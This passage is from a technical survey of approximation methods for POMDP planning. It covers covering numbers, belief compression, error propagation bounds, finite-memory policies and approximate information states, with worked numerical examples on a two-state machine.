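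Other features of a problem also keep the covering number down. Informative observations concentrate a belief on a few states. If the two-state machine's sensor were right 95% of the time, no belief between 0.33 and 0.69 could occur, and two of the ten cells would stay empty. Very poor observations can help too, because they produce smooth beliefs that a few numbers describe. The covering number can also stay low for a robot that moves through a large open area without looking around. If its moves work the same way everywhere, their order doesn't affect its belief. There are about 1.1 trillion sequences of twenty moves in four directions, but they lead to only 1,771 different beliefs.

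A planner would ideally cover only the beliefs that arise under the best policy, which may be very few. But Hsu and colleagues show that even when this set has a small covering number, estimating the optimal value to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard. This means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known.

The proof uses a searcher looking for a target hidden at one of the points of a network. Moving between unconnected points carries twice the penalty of moving between connected ones. If some route follows connections to visit every point exactly once and return to its start, the best policy is to follow it, and the searcher meets only about as many beliefs as there are points. But deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. Planning would be fast if someone supplied a set of representatives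 that covered the beliefs on the best route, so the difficulty lies in finding out which beliefs those are.

Experiments support the covering number as a measure of difficulty, at least on small problems. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* (Zhang, Littman and Chen, 2012) reports that, on several small benchmarks, the covering number indicated how hard each problem was far better than the number of states did, both for planning with a known model and for learning one. The paper also gives a learning algorithm that provably converges but needs the covering number as an input. *Covering Number for Efficient Heuristic-Based POMDP Planning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2014) extends the measure to the beliefs a planner reaches when rules of thumb guide its search. The paper's planner matched the best existing ones on 65 small problems and beat them on four larger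 ones.

The covering number has recently been used in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would do from data that a different policy produced. According to *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026), existing methods treat every history separately, so their difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the run. The paper groups nearby beliefs instead. An evaluator who probes an agent from outside can use neighbourhoods of beliefs in a similar way. Grover and Dimitrakakis note that the covering number is typically unknown. An error bound stated in terms of it may therefore be correct without helping a designer decide how much memory to provide.

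### Beliefs that need only a few numbers

A designer can also compress beliefs before grouping them. A robot's belief about its location in a building usually has one or two peaks, which vary in position, width and total probability. A few numbers may describe such a belief even if the map has thousands of cells.

Roy, Gordon and Thrun (2005), in *Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression*, use a sample of beliefs to look for a few numbers that can describe each one. The standard tool is principal components analysis (PCA), which describes each item as a weighted sum of a few basis vectors and chooses the vectors to minimise squared error. PCA works badly on probabilities. In a test maze with 200 states, three numbers were enough to describe every belief, but PCA needed between 10 and 15. Its reconstructions contained false peaks and negative probabilities. The errors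 were worst where the true probability was close to zero, which is most of the map in a typical robot belief.

Roy and colleagues therefore use an exponential-family version of PCA, which reconstructs a belief b from a short vector b̃ as

b ≈ exp(U b̃)

where the columns of U are the basis vectors. The exponential keeps every reconstructed probability above zero. The method chooses U and b̃ to minimise a form of KL divergence, which puts more weight on errors in small probabilities. It alternates between improving U with the short vectors held fixed and improving the short vectors with U held fixed. Each of these steps has a single best answer, although the whole process can settle on a solution that is not the best overall. In the test maze, four basis vectors brought the average KL divergence down to 0.018. The fourth was needed because the method has to represent the total probability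 as well.

The compressed beliefs still form a continuous range, so the method clusters them by picking a set of representatives. To work out where an action leads from a representative, it expands the representative into a full belief, applies the Bayes update, compresses the result and maps it to a nearby representative. Ordinary value iteration then finds a policy.

All the robot experiments were simulations, each with a sample of 500 beliefs. On a map with 799 states, five basis vectors gave an average KL divergence of 0.02. Six were enough for a map of Longwood, a retirement home in Pittsburgh. In a corridor task, the robot had no information about which of two places it had started in. With a controller that treated the most likely state as the true one, it announced its arrival in the wrong place about half the time. With the policy based on compressed beliefs, it drove past the goal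 to a laboratory door, used the door to work out its position and then returned to the goal.

The hardest task was to find a person wandering around a building, on a map of 20,230 cells. Six basis vectors represented the beliefs better than 40 from ordinary PCA, and the best resulting policy found people almost as quickly as a controller that could always see them. The policy from ordinary PCA was about six times worse. The choice of representatives mattered as much as the compression. The initial set gave poor results, and performance became good only after the method added more representatives where the model's predictions didn't match experience.

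None of this bounds the loss in value. By Pinsker's inequality, an average KL divergence of 0.02 limits the average L1 error to 0.2, but the error on a particular belief can be larger. These tasks also had no discounting, so the limit Rmax/(1 − γ) is infinite and the earlier argument about nearby beliefs gives no useful bound for them. The sampled beliefs came from hand-written controllers, and a new policy may lead to beliefs unlike any in the sample. Roy and colleagues suggest checking for this by measuring how well the compression reconstructs new beliefs as they arise. They would also prefer to minimise control errors directly. Poupart and Boutilier's value-directed compression does this, but it allows only linear summaries, and Roy and colleagues argue that real beliefs tend to lie on curved surfaces.

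The method also assumes that one set of basis vectors suits every belief. If a robot's beliefs fall into two families with different shapes, a single set has to be large enough for both. In *Decomposing large-scale POMDP via belief state analysis*, Li, Cheung and Liu (2005) cluster the beliefs before compressing them. They conjecture that beliefs close together in time have few degrees of freedom, because a robot's situation rarely changes completely from one step to the next. They therefore group beliefs by both similarity and closeness in time. Each cluster becomes a smaller planning problem with its own compression.

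On Hallway2, a standard simulated navigation problem, this approach earned more long-term reward than compression alone. One test problem is weak evidence for a general conjecture, and a robot that suddenly recognises a landmark would be an exception because its belief can change shape in a single step. A later paper, *Improving POMDP tractability via belief compression and clustering*, combines the approach with value-directed compression.

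### Grouping what a limited agent knows or can tell apart

So far the agent has known the rules of its world and been unsure only of the current state, but it may also be unsure of the rules. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) is about an agent that sees the state of the world but does not know which of a finite list of environments it is in. The agent gives each candidate a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes what happens. To plan perfectly, it must consider every state of knowledge it could reach, because an action that brings little reward now may reveal which environment it is in.

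Epistemic state abstraction groups these states of knowledge around representatives, chosen so that every possible state is within total variation distance δ of one. The representatives always include the states in which the agent is certain of one candidate environment, so the simplified problem still has a moment when the agent has nothing left to learn. After that, the planner can use the ordinary best policy for the environment the agent has identified. Coarser grouping can make this moment come sooner and reduce the computation needed for planning.

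Arumugam and Singh prove that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a run lasts H steps, the agent's value loss from step h onwards is at most

4δ (H − h)(H − h + 1)²

For a run of ten steps, the loss from the first step is at most 3,600δ. No agent can earn more than 10 in such a run, so the bound is vacuous unless δ is below 0.0028. The bound also assumes that the list of environments is finite and contains the true one. The paper has no experiments, so it does not show how much an agent would actually lose with a coarser grouping.

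Coarse grouping can cause what Arumugam and Singh call premature convergence, a more serious form of the problem of rounding 0.981 to 1. Suppose an agent can see the two-state machine directly but does not know whether it switches with probability 0.1 or 0.3 at each step, and considers the two equally likely. After twelve steps without a switch, the agent gives the lower rate a probability of 0.953. If it rounds anything within 0.05 of certainty to certainty and stores the result, no later observation will change its belief about the rate, even if that belief is wrong. A machine with the higher rate stays put for its first twelve steps in about 1.4% of runs. Rounding is less serious for beliefs about the machine's state, because the state can change and so restore some doubt, while the switching rate is fixed.

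*The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) groups histories instead of beliefs, according to whether an agent with limited memory could tell them apart. For each controller with at most m memory states, it compares the probability distributions over the observation sequences that could follow two histories when that controller acts. The distance between the histories is the largest Wasserstein distance that any of these controllers can produce. Two histories go into the same group if their distance is zero, because no agent of that size can exploit the difference between them.

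Nixon proves that for any fixed set of controllers, exactly one smallest grouping preserves every distribution of observations they can produce. If the reward depends only on the agent's observations and actions, a version of the grouping built for controllers that can also track time preserves the value of each of their policies exactly. This guarantee is stronger than a belief-distance bound can give, and it lets the agent forget anything that doesn't affect its observations.

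The guarantee does not cover rewards that depend on the hidden state. For these Nixon gives an approximate bound. If histories in the same group are at most ε apart, the value of a policy over T steps changes by at most

L_R × T × ε

where L_R is a Lipschitz constant that limits how much the expected reward can differ between two histories, relative to the distance between them. In a standard test problem called Tiger, the agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one. Listening costs 1 and gives a noisy clue, opening the safe door earns 10 and opening the other costs 100. Nixon sets L_R at 110, the difference between the best and worst rewards. With T = 4 and ε = 0.1 the bound is 44, although no agent can earn more than 40 in four steps, and Nixon himself describes it as vacuous for this problem.

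For some hidden rewards, no finite L_R is large enough. Suppose the two-state machine starts in either state with equal probability, and its sensor works for the first report and then breaks, so that every later report is a coin toss. The belief in A is 0.85 after a first report of "A" and 0.15 after "B". In either case the agent could win 0.78 on average by betting on the reported state. But later observations have the same distribution after either report, so the distance between the two histories is zero and the grouping merges them. The merged agent has a belief of 0.5, so it passes and receives 0.7, losing 0.08 even though ε is zero. Nixon acknowledges that L_R can be arbitrarily large when rewards depend on distinctions the observations do not reveal. But he also offers the range of rewards as a generally valid value for L_R, which this example contradicts.

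The exact grouping is also slow to compute. On Tiger with ten steps, it reduced 2,047 histories to 1,024 groups, and planning with it took about 1,200 seconds, compared with about one second without it. Cruder versions compress much more. On RockSample, where a robot inspects and collects rocks, one reduced 257 states to three and made planning about 15 times faster with no loss of value. However, the test covered only three steps, and Nixon presents such results as exploratory because no certificate connects them to the theorem.

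Nixon's tests of the exact grouping with Tiger's real reward also found no loss, but they were not demanding. The controllers could not react to what they heard, and the best one listened at every step. Merging histories could not have made such a controller do worse, because it would have acted the same way after every history. Nixon also tried Tiger's real reward with controllers that have two memory states and can react to a clue, but those tests used a cruder grouping.

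## Working out whether belief errors fade or build up

If an agent stores only a rounded belief, each rounding error feeds into its next update. The table follows such an agent in the two-state machine. The agent uses the ten cells of width 0.1, stores the midpoint of the cell its belief falls in, and starts out certain of A.

| Report | Exact belief in A | Agent's belief before rounding | Belief the agent stores |
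|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.95 |
| "B" | 0.575 | 0.520 | 0.55 |
| "B" | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.15 |
| "A" | 0.650 | 0.615 | 0.65 |

The first rounding moves the belief by 0.031, and the next update widens this error to 0.055. But after the fourth report, the stored belief happens to match the exact one. To predict whether later errors will grow, we need to know how each half of the update changes an error.

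### What one update does to an error

The prediction step turns a belief p into 0.1 + 0.8p, so it multiplies the gap between any two beliefs by 0.8. This factor is 1 − η, where η is the mixing rate. The mixing rate is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action. From A, the machine moves to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1. From B, it moves to A with probability 0.1 and to B with probability 0.9. The overlap is 0.1 + 0.1, so η = 0.2.

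A surprising report can widen the gap between the exact belief and the agent's by more than the prediction step narrowed it. Suppose the exact belief is 1 and the agent's is 0.9375. The prediction step brings them to 0.90 and 0.85, which narrows the gap from 0.0625 to 0.05. If the report is then "B", they become 0.614 and 0.5, and the gap grows to 0.114. After "A", it would shrink to 0.011. Since "B" has a probability of 0.22, the average gap after the report is 0.034, which is smaller than the gap before it.

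In this machine the expected gap always narrows. If the agent gives the report "A" a probability of P, updating on the report it receives multiplies the expected gap by 0.1275/(P(1 − P)). P always lies between 0.22 and 0.78, so this factor is at most 0.743. With the prediction step included, each step multiplies the expected gap by at most 0.8 × 0.743 = 0.594. Each rounding adds at most 0.1 to the L1 error, so the expected L1 error never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.594), or about 0.25.

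### A bound that needs only the mixing rate

That calculation used every number in the machine, but Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, proved a general result that needs only η. If each simplification adds at most ε to the KL divergence of the agent's belief from the exact one, the expected divergence never exceeds ε/η.

The proof uses KL divergence because it behaves well in both halves of the update. Euclidean distance does not, since in some cases every possible observation increases it. The proof follows the divergence through one step.

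1. **Prediction.** For any two beliefs, the transition is equivalent to a process with two stages. In the first, the world forgets its present state with probability η. In the second, a world that has forgotten draws its next state from a distribution that is the same for both beliefs, and any other world follows the rest of the transition probabilities. In the two-state machine, this means tossing a fair coin for the next state with probability 0.2 and otherwise staying put. The first stage multiplies the divergence by exactly 1 − η. The second cannot increase it, because passing two distributions through the same random process never does.
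2. **Correction.** The divergence before an observation equals the divergence between the two forecasts of that observation plus the expected divergence afterwards. The expected divergence therefore cannot rise. For the beliefs 0.90 and 0.85, it starts at 0.0109 and averages 0.0076 after the report, although the report "B" raises it to 0.0261.
3. **Simplification.** This adds at most ε. An error made k steps ago has since shrunk by a factor of (1 − η)ᵏ, so the total is at most ε + (1 − η)ε + (1 − η)²ε + … = ε/η.

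For the two-state machine, the limit is 5ε. However, ε is not simply the divergence between the belief before and after rounding. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two small divergences in a row can add up to a large one. Boyen and Koller therefore define ε as a limit on the increase in divergence from the exact belief b, when the agent replaces its updated belief b̂ with a simpler one b̃:

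D(b ‖ b̃) − D(b ‖ b̂) ≤ ε

The designer usually doesn't know b, but the condition holds if simplification never divides any state's probability by more than e^ε. In the ten-cell scheme, rounding 0.90 to 0.95 halves the probability of B, so ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The limit on expected divergence is then 3.5. By Pinsker's inequality, this allows an L1 error of 2.6, which is above the maximum possible value of 2, so the bound is vacuous. The actual expected error is at most 0.25.

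The theorem also covers only the average error over histories. Boyen and Koller point out that the error may be large after a very unlikely sequence of observations. It tends to shrink again, because the prediction step reduces the divergence by the same factor however large it is. But the prediction step is no longer guaranteed to reduce the divergence when η is zero, as it is for a hidden fact that never changes, such as the machine's switching rate.

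### Worlds with many parts

Boyen and Koller were interested in worlds with too many variables for an agent to store an exact belief about all of them together. In such a world the mixing rate can be tiny even if every part mixes well. For example, ten independent copies of the two-state machine each have a mixing rate of 0.2, but the rate for all ten together is only 0.0018. That rate is the overlap between the distribution of next states when all ten start in A and the distribution when all ten start in B. The limit on the expected divergence therefore rises from 5ε to about 560ε.

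This low rate reflects a real problem. Suppose all ten machines are in A, but the agent gives some probability to all ten being in B. After one step, these two possibilities are still almost as far apart as before, because several machines would have to switch at once to bring them together. But if the agent's simplified belief treats the machines as independent, the full rate of 0.2 applies to the whole system, even if the exact belief contains correlations.

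When the parts influence one another, some of this advantage disappears. If each part depends on at most r parts, influences at most q, and has a mixing rate of at least η, the theorem guarantees a rate of (η/r)^q for the whole. With η = 0.2 and r = q = 2, this is 0.01. The guaranteed rate falls especially quickly as q grows, because a part's old state has a more lasting effect when the part influences many others.

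Dividing the world into smaller groups of variables usually improves mixing and speeds up updates, but treating correlated groups as independent adds a larger error at each step. In Boyen and Koller's tests on models of a water purification plant and freeway traffic, the method was orders of magnitude faster than exact updating and only slightly less accurate.

### From divergence to lost reward

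McAllester and Singh (1999), in *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification*, turned this theorem into a bound on lost value. Their agent simplifies its belief after every update and plans by searching forward as if the simplified beliefs were exact. The planner's own error, δ, is how far its policy may fall short of the best policy in the simplified model.

Their printed definition of an acceptable simplifier appears to contain a slip. Its second term compares the agent's updated belief with the exact belief before the latest action and observation. The sentence introducing the formula implies that both terms should use the exact belief after that action and observation, as Boyen and Koller do when they define ε. The derivation below uses the corrected definition.

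1. **Belief error.** The expected KL divergence is at most ε/η. Pinsker's inequality limits the square of the L1 error to twice the divergence, and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The expected L1 error is therefore at most d = √(2ε/η).
2. **Forecast errors.** The agent's forecasts are averages weighted by its belief. The expected L1 error in its forecast of the next observation is thus at most d, and the expected error in its forecast of the next reward is at most Rmax × d.
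3. **Value of a fixed policy.** Let Δ be the largest expected difference, at any step, between a policy's true value and its value in the simplified model. The reward error contributes at most Rmax d. The observation error contributes at most γ Vmax d, where Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ) is the highest possible value. The difference that remains at the next step contributes at most γΔ. The first two contributions add up to Vmax d, so Δ ≤ Vmax d + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ Rmax d/(1 − γ)².
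4. **Choice of policy.** The agent's true value can differ from its value in the simplified model by Δ, and the planner can fall short of the best simplified value by δ. The best simplified value can differ from the best true value by 2Δ, since the two models may have different best policies.

Adding these up limits the expected value loss, at any step of the run, to

δ + 3Rmax/(1 − γ)² × √(2ε/η)

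In the two-state machine with δ = 0, the bound is 300 × √(10ε). An ε of 0.01 gives a bound of about 95, although the highest possible value is 10. The bound is vacuous unless ε is below about 10⁻⁴, and a bound of 1 requires an ε of about 10⁻⁶. Guaranteeing that ε with Boyen and Koller's test takes about 900,000 representatives, even if each is placed as well as possible. Setting δ to 0 is also optimistic, because under the planner's formulas, guaranteeing even a δ of 1 requires a search 83 steps deep with about ten billion sampled observations for each action considered.

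A bound made for this machine is much tighter. Suppose the agent rounds the log-odds of A, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of p. A report adds the same amount to the log-odds of both beliefs, so the gap between them stays the same. The prediction step multiplies the gap by at most 0.8. If each rounding moves the log-odds by at most 0.1, the gap never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, whatever the reports are. Forty representatives cover every belief the agent can hold after a report, and one more covers the known start. With these 41, the agent loses less than 0.09 on any bet and less than 0.9 over the whole run.

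This guarantee holds for every history, while McAllester and Singh's holds on average. Their bound, like Hsu and colleagues', has to cover a whole class of problems, and it assumes that each step of the derivation loses as much as possible.

### When the world does not mix

McAllester and Singh's second theorem needs no mixing, but its bound grows with time. Here ε is the largest L1 error that a single simplification can introduce. Conditioning on an observation at most doubles the expected L1 error. This doubling does not repeat with every new observation, because the proof treats the whole later sequence as one large observation. An error of ε therefore leaves an expected error of at most 2ε at any later time. Another 2ε allows for the fact that the simplified belief also changes how likely each later history appears. The expected L1 error after t steps is then at most 4ε(t + 1), and the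 expected value loss from step t onwards is at most

δ + 12εRmax/(1 − γ)³ + 12εRmax t/(1 − γ)²

For a machine that never switches, with the same rewards and discount and δ = 0, the bound is 12,000ε + 1,200εt. An ε of 0.000083 gives a bound of 1 at the start, 2 after ten steps and 10 after ninety, when it becomes vacuous. The bound is finite at the start because discounting gives little weight to errors in the distant future. A bound like this can still be useful if the agent runs only briefly or regularly learns the true state.

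### Errors that observations correct

The growing bound ignores what the agent learns from its observations. Even if the machine never switched, a wrong belief about its state would not last long, because an 85% accurate sensor soon reveals the truth. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, bound the error using this effect alone, with no assumption about how the world changes. They require that different beliefs lead to different forecasts of the next observation. Writing Ob for the forecast that follows from belief b, there must be a number ω above 0 such that, for any two beliefs,

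‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ ω ‖b − b′‖₁

They call this property observability. For the two-state machine, ω = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and ω would be the same if the machine never switched.

Suppose an agent forgets everything at some step, adopts a uniform belief over the S states, and updates correctly from then on. The theorem shows that the expected L1 gap between its belief and the exact one falls below ε after a number of steps proportional to log(S/ε)/ω⁴. An earlier argument, based on the expected KL divergence, showed only that the gap closes polynomially, with a number of steps proportional to 1/ε.

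An observation reduces the expected divergence between the exact belief and the agent's only by the divergence between their forecasts of that observation. When the beliefs are close in L1, this reduction can be tiny compared with the divergence that remains. For example, suppose the machine never switches, the exact belief in A is 0.01 and the agent's is 0.0001. The divergence is 0.0362, but the two forecasts of the next report are almost identical, so the report reduces the expected divergence by only 0.5%. In general, a divergence of x may fall by only about ω²x² per step. At that rate, each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

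Golowich and colleagues get around this by tracking the square root of the divergence. In the example, the divergence rises to 0.195 after the report "A" and falls to 0.006 after "B". The average hardly changes, but the average square root falls by 28%, because the square root gives less weight to rare large values. They prove that, in general, the expected square root shrinks by a fixed factor while the divergence is at most 1, because either the divergence varies a lot between observations or the beliefs are far enough apart in L1 for the average itself to fall.

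The divergence may still jump to a high value occasionally, so this argument gives a number of steps proportional to about log²(1/ε)/ω². A second proof uses the Rényi divergence, a variant of KL that gives more weight to large probability ratios. This proof removes the extra logarithm but replaces ω² with ω⁴.

These theorems establish how the error depends on S, ε and ω, but their constants are too large for a designer to use them to choose a memory size. For the two-state machine, the proof with square roots guarantees a reduction of only 0.003% per step while the divergence is at most 1. By that bound, the agent would need to remember about 470,000 steps to guarantee an expected L1 error of at most 0.1. The exact factor of 0.594 shows that five steps are enough.

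The starting belief also matters. A follow-up, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), extends the result from a uniform starting belief to any that gives every possible state enough probability. If no state's true probability is more than 1/φ times the probability the agent gives it, 1/φ replaces S. The guarantee does not cover an agent that gives a possible state zero probability.

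Observability is also a demanding condition, because it requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. In Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor, where three of the four cells look the same, ω is zero. The condition can fail even when every two states look different. If the readings in a third state were an even mixture of those in A and B, an agent sure of the third state would make the same forecast as one evenly divided between A and B.

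Bounds can be hard to compare when they measure distance differently. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) considers a version of observability that uses Euclidean distance. With S states, a value of 0.7 on that measure guarantees only 0.7/√S on the L1 measure, or 0.07 for 100 states. The required number of steps depends on 1/ω⁴, where ω is the L1 value, so it grows by a factor of 10,000.

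### Remembering only recent events

Golowich and colleagues' result suggests a simple form of compression. The agent remembers its last N actions and observations, and works out its belief from them as if it had known nothing before. Each belief then contains a single error, from the wrong starting point, which may or may not fade within N steps. Researchers call an update rule that makes this error fade a stable filter. Sometimes the error doesn't fade at all. For example, if the machine never switched and its sensor broke after the first report, an agent that forgot that report could never recover that information.

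*Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (Kara and Yüksel, 2022) shows how the value loss of such an agent depends on N. Their planner starts from a fixed guess about the state and computes the belief that follows from each possible window of N actions and N + 1 observations. It then treats these beliefs as the states of a fully observed problem. With N = 4, the two-state machine has 2,592 windows, or 32 if the designer leaves out the bets, which carry no information about the state.

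They bound the value loss by a constant times

((1 − η)(2 − θ))ᴺ

where θ is the least overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. The factor 1 − η comes from the prediction step, and 2 − θ is the most by which an observation can widen the expected L1 gap. The bound shrinks as N grows only if the product is below 1. For the two-state machine θ is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, so the product is 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36 and the condition fails. Yet the expected gap in this machine shrinks by a factor of at most 0.594 at every step. With a memory of five reports, that factor limits the total value loss to 0.6.

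A more accurate sensor makes the condition harder to meet. For the two-state machine, a perfect sensor would give a product of 1.6, even though the agent would then know the state after every report. The machine meets the condition only if its sensor is less than 62.5% accurate. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives an example with four states, a mixing rate of 0.5 and a sensor that errs with probability e. The product is then 1 − e, so if the sensor errs 1% of the time, the agent needs about 230 steps of memory to cut this bound to a tenth of its initial value.

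Kara and Yüksel's experiments confirm that the condition is stricter than necessary. They simulated an agent that decides when to repair a machine, using a sensor that is wrong 30% of the time in one version and 1% in another. Neither version meets the condition, but in both the loss fell towards zero as the window grew to five steps, and it fell faster with the more accurate sensor.

The discount factor γ must also be small. With the paper's constants, the main theorem would require γ to be below 0.04 for the two-state machine. An alternative theorem, which uses the worst-case error instead of the average, allows γ up to 0.52, still well below the machine's 0.9.

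These conditions are worth checking against the original when taken from later papers. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025), which applies finite windows to reinforcement learning, prints the condition with 1 − θ in place of 2 − θ. Kara and Yüksel's theorem doesn't support the 1 − θ version, which the two-state machine would easily satisfy with a product of 0.56.

Definitions of stability also differ. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) requires any two beliefs to move closer after every possible observation, which is a much stronger condition than moving closer on average. The two-state machine meets this condition when distance is measured by log-odds but not when it is measured by L1 distance, because the report "B" can move two beliefs further apart in L1.

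When a sensor gives a continuous reading, such as a distance or a temperature, there are infinitely many possible windows. In *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces*, Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025) sort the readings into a finite number of bins and bound the value lost through both the binning and the limited window. They also prove that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy of this kind from experience if its filter is stable enough.

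Sorting readings into bins discards information, but it can only increase θ, so it makes Kara and Yüksel's stability condition easier to meet. The condition may still require a very noisy sensor. In one of their examples with two bins, the sensor noise needs a standard deviation at least 1.65 times the strongest signal, even though the hidden state changes very unpredictably.

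## Bounding lost value from prediction errors

Most of the bounds so far compare the agent's belief with the exact one, but computing the exact belief requires the environment's true probabilities, which an agent that learns from experience does not have. In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by treating the environment as a black box that takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards. They judge a summary of the history only by its predictions, without reference to hidden states.

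### What a summary has to predict

An information state applies Poupart and Boutilier's idea of lossless compression to histories. It is a summary that, for every history and action, gives the same expected reward and the same distribution over the next summary as the full history does. The exact belief qualifies, but a simpler summary may too. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a factory machine whose wear is visible only when someone stops it for inspection. The machine's condition after its last inspection and the time since then together form an information state. An agent can track both without knowing how fast the machine wears.

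An approximate information state, or AIS, is a summary ẑ of the history h that comes with a predictor r̂ of the next reward and a predictor P̂ of the next summary ẑ′. For every history h and action a, it must satisfy

|E[r | h, a] − r̂(ẑ, a)| ≤ ε

d(P(ẑ′ | h, a), P̂(ẑ′ | ẑ, a)) ≤ δ

where d is a distance between distributions. An alternative definition keeps the condition on rewards but replaces the other one. The agent must be able to compute ẑ′ from ẑ, the action and the new observation o, and it must predict that observation to within

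d(P(o | h, a), P̂(o | ẑ, a)) ≤ δ/κ

Here κ is the largest factor by which the update can multiply the distance between two distributions. For total variation it is 1, and for the Wasserstein distance it is the Lipschitz constant of the update with respect to the observation. A summary that meets this definition also meets the original one with the same ε and δ.

Predictions of observations are often easier to test, because the observations are in the data whatever summary the agent uses. But the alternative definition can require the summary to predict more than the task needs. Suppose the lamp beside the two-state machine were visible and usually stayed on or off for a while. The belief p that the machine is in A would still be an information state, but it would predict the next observation badly.

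Zhu's example of a summary that is the same after every history has a δ of zero, but the condition on rewards rules it out. In the two-state machine, a bet on A has a 0.9 chance of winning at the start, which may later fall as low as 0.12, so a single prediction for all histories gives an ε of at least 0.39.

### The theorem

The distance d can be any integral probability metric. Such a metric starts from a set F of test functions and finds the largest difference that any of them can have in its average under the two distributions:

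d(μ, ν) = sup over f in F of |E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]|

Let V̂ be the value function that the agent computes by treating its model as exact:

V̂(ẑ) = maxₐ { r̂(ẑ, a) + γ E[V̂(ẑ′)] }, with ẑ′ drawn from P̂(· | ẑ, a)

An error of δ in predicting the next summary changes the expected value of V̂ by at most ρ(V̂) × δ. Here ρ(V̂) is the smallest number by which we must divide V̂ to bring it into F. We may first add any constant to V̂, because the constant cancels out when we compare expected values. The size of ρ(V̂) depends on the distance used to measure δ.

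| Distance | Test functions | ρ(V̂) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, as the full L1 distance | Values between −1 and 1 | Half the gap between the highest and lowest values of V̂ |
| Wasserstein | Lipschitz constant at most 1 | Lipschitz constant of V̂ |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Norm at most 1 in a chosen space of functions | Norm of V̂ in that space |

The theorem for discounted rewards uses the quantity

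α = (ε + γ ρ(V̂) δ)/(1 − γ)

After any history, the agent's forecast V̂ is within α of the best achievable value. An agent that always takes the action that looks best in its model loses at most 2α in value.

The proof is short. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all histories, between the best achievable value and V̂. When the agent evaluates an action, its reward prediction is off by at most ε. The wrong distribution over the next summary adds at most γρ(V̂)δ, and the error in V̂ at the next step adds at most γΔ. Therefore

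Δ ≤ ε + γρ(V̂)δ + γΔ

which gives Δ ≤ α. V̂ is also what the agent's policy would earn if the model were exact, so the same argument shows that the policy's true value is within α of V̂. The best value and the agent's value are both within α of V̂, so they are at most 2α apart.

### A case with numbers

Take γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.02 and rewards between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds 10. Subramanian and colleagues define total variation as the full L1 distance, which is twice the usual definition. The values of V̂ span at most 10, so ρ(V̂) is at most 5 and

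α = (0.01 + 0.9 × 5 × 0.02)/0.1 = 1.0

The agent's forecast is off by at most 1, and its value loss is at most 2. Nine tenths of each limit comes from δ, which here is the full L1 distance. Total variation is usually defined as half that distance, so if an evaluator measured δ = 0.02 by the usual definition, the L1 distance would be 0.04 and the limits would be 1.9 and 3.8.

In the two-state machine, an agent meets both conditions if its stored belief in A is never off by more than 0.0125. Its estimate of a bet is then off by at most 0.01, and its forecast of the next report by at most 0.014 in L1. The agent can always pass and receive 0.7, and it never expects more than 0.9 from a bet, so V̂ lies between 7 and 9 and ρ(V̂) is at most 1. That lowers the limits to 0.28 for the forecast and 0.56 for the value loss. The actual loss is even smaller, because an agent that misjudges a bet by 0.01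 loses at most 0.01 a step, or 0.1 over the whole run.

The theorem also improves on an earlier bound for summaries that determine the belief to within an L1 error of e. For rewards no larger than 1 in size, François-Lavet and colleagues (2019) bounded the value loss by 2e/(1 − γ)³, and Subramanian and colleagues reduce this to 2e/(1 − γ) + 6γe/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, the bound falls from 2,000e to 560e. A belief in A that is off by 0.0125 has an L1 error of 0.025, so the new bound is still 14, which is vacuous. Judging the same summary by its predictions gave a bound of 2, even before we used the range of V̂.

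### How the distance changes the result

The choice of distance matters most when the summary is a vector of continuous numbers, as in a neural network. Suppose the model is certain that the next summary will be 0.91, but the actual summary is 0.90. The L1 distance is 2, and with ρ(V̂) = 5 this error alone adds 90 to α. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01, but the bound based on it is useful only if V̂ has no steep slopes. If two summaries 0.01 apart can differ by 5 in value, the Lipschitz constant is at least 500, and the same error adds 45 to α.

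Some distances can be zero even when a model's predictions are wrong. In their experiments, Subramanian and colleagues used a version of maximum mean discrepancy with linear test functions, which compares only the means of the two distributions. Under this distance, a model that always predicts 0 has no error if the true outcome is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The theorem still holds, but ρ(V̂) is infinite unless the value is a linear function of what the model predicts. The paper recommends this distance for continuous quantities only if they are nearly deterministic.

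For any choice of distance, the product ρ(V̂)δ is only an upper limit on the error in the expected next value. Subramanian and colleagues show that the theorem also holds with that error in place of the product. This can make the bound much tighter, because mistaking one summary for another adds no error to the expected next value if both summaries have the same value.

### Learned summaries

Subramanian and colleagues also trained neural networks to produce such summaries. They used a recurrent network to summarise the history, and other networks to predict rewards and observations and to choose actions. Training reduced a weighted sum of the squared reward and prediction errors, averaged over the agent's own experience. The theorem's ε and δ bound the worst errors over all histories, so a low training loss does not determine their values.

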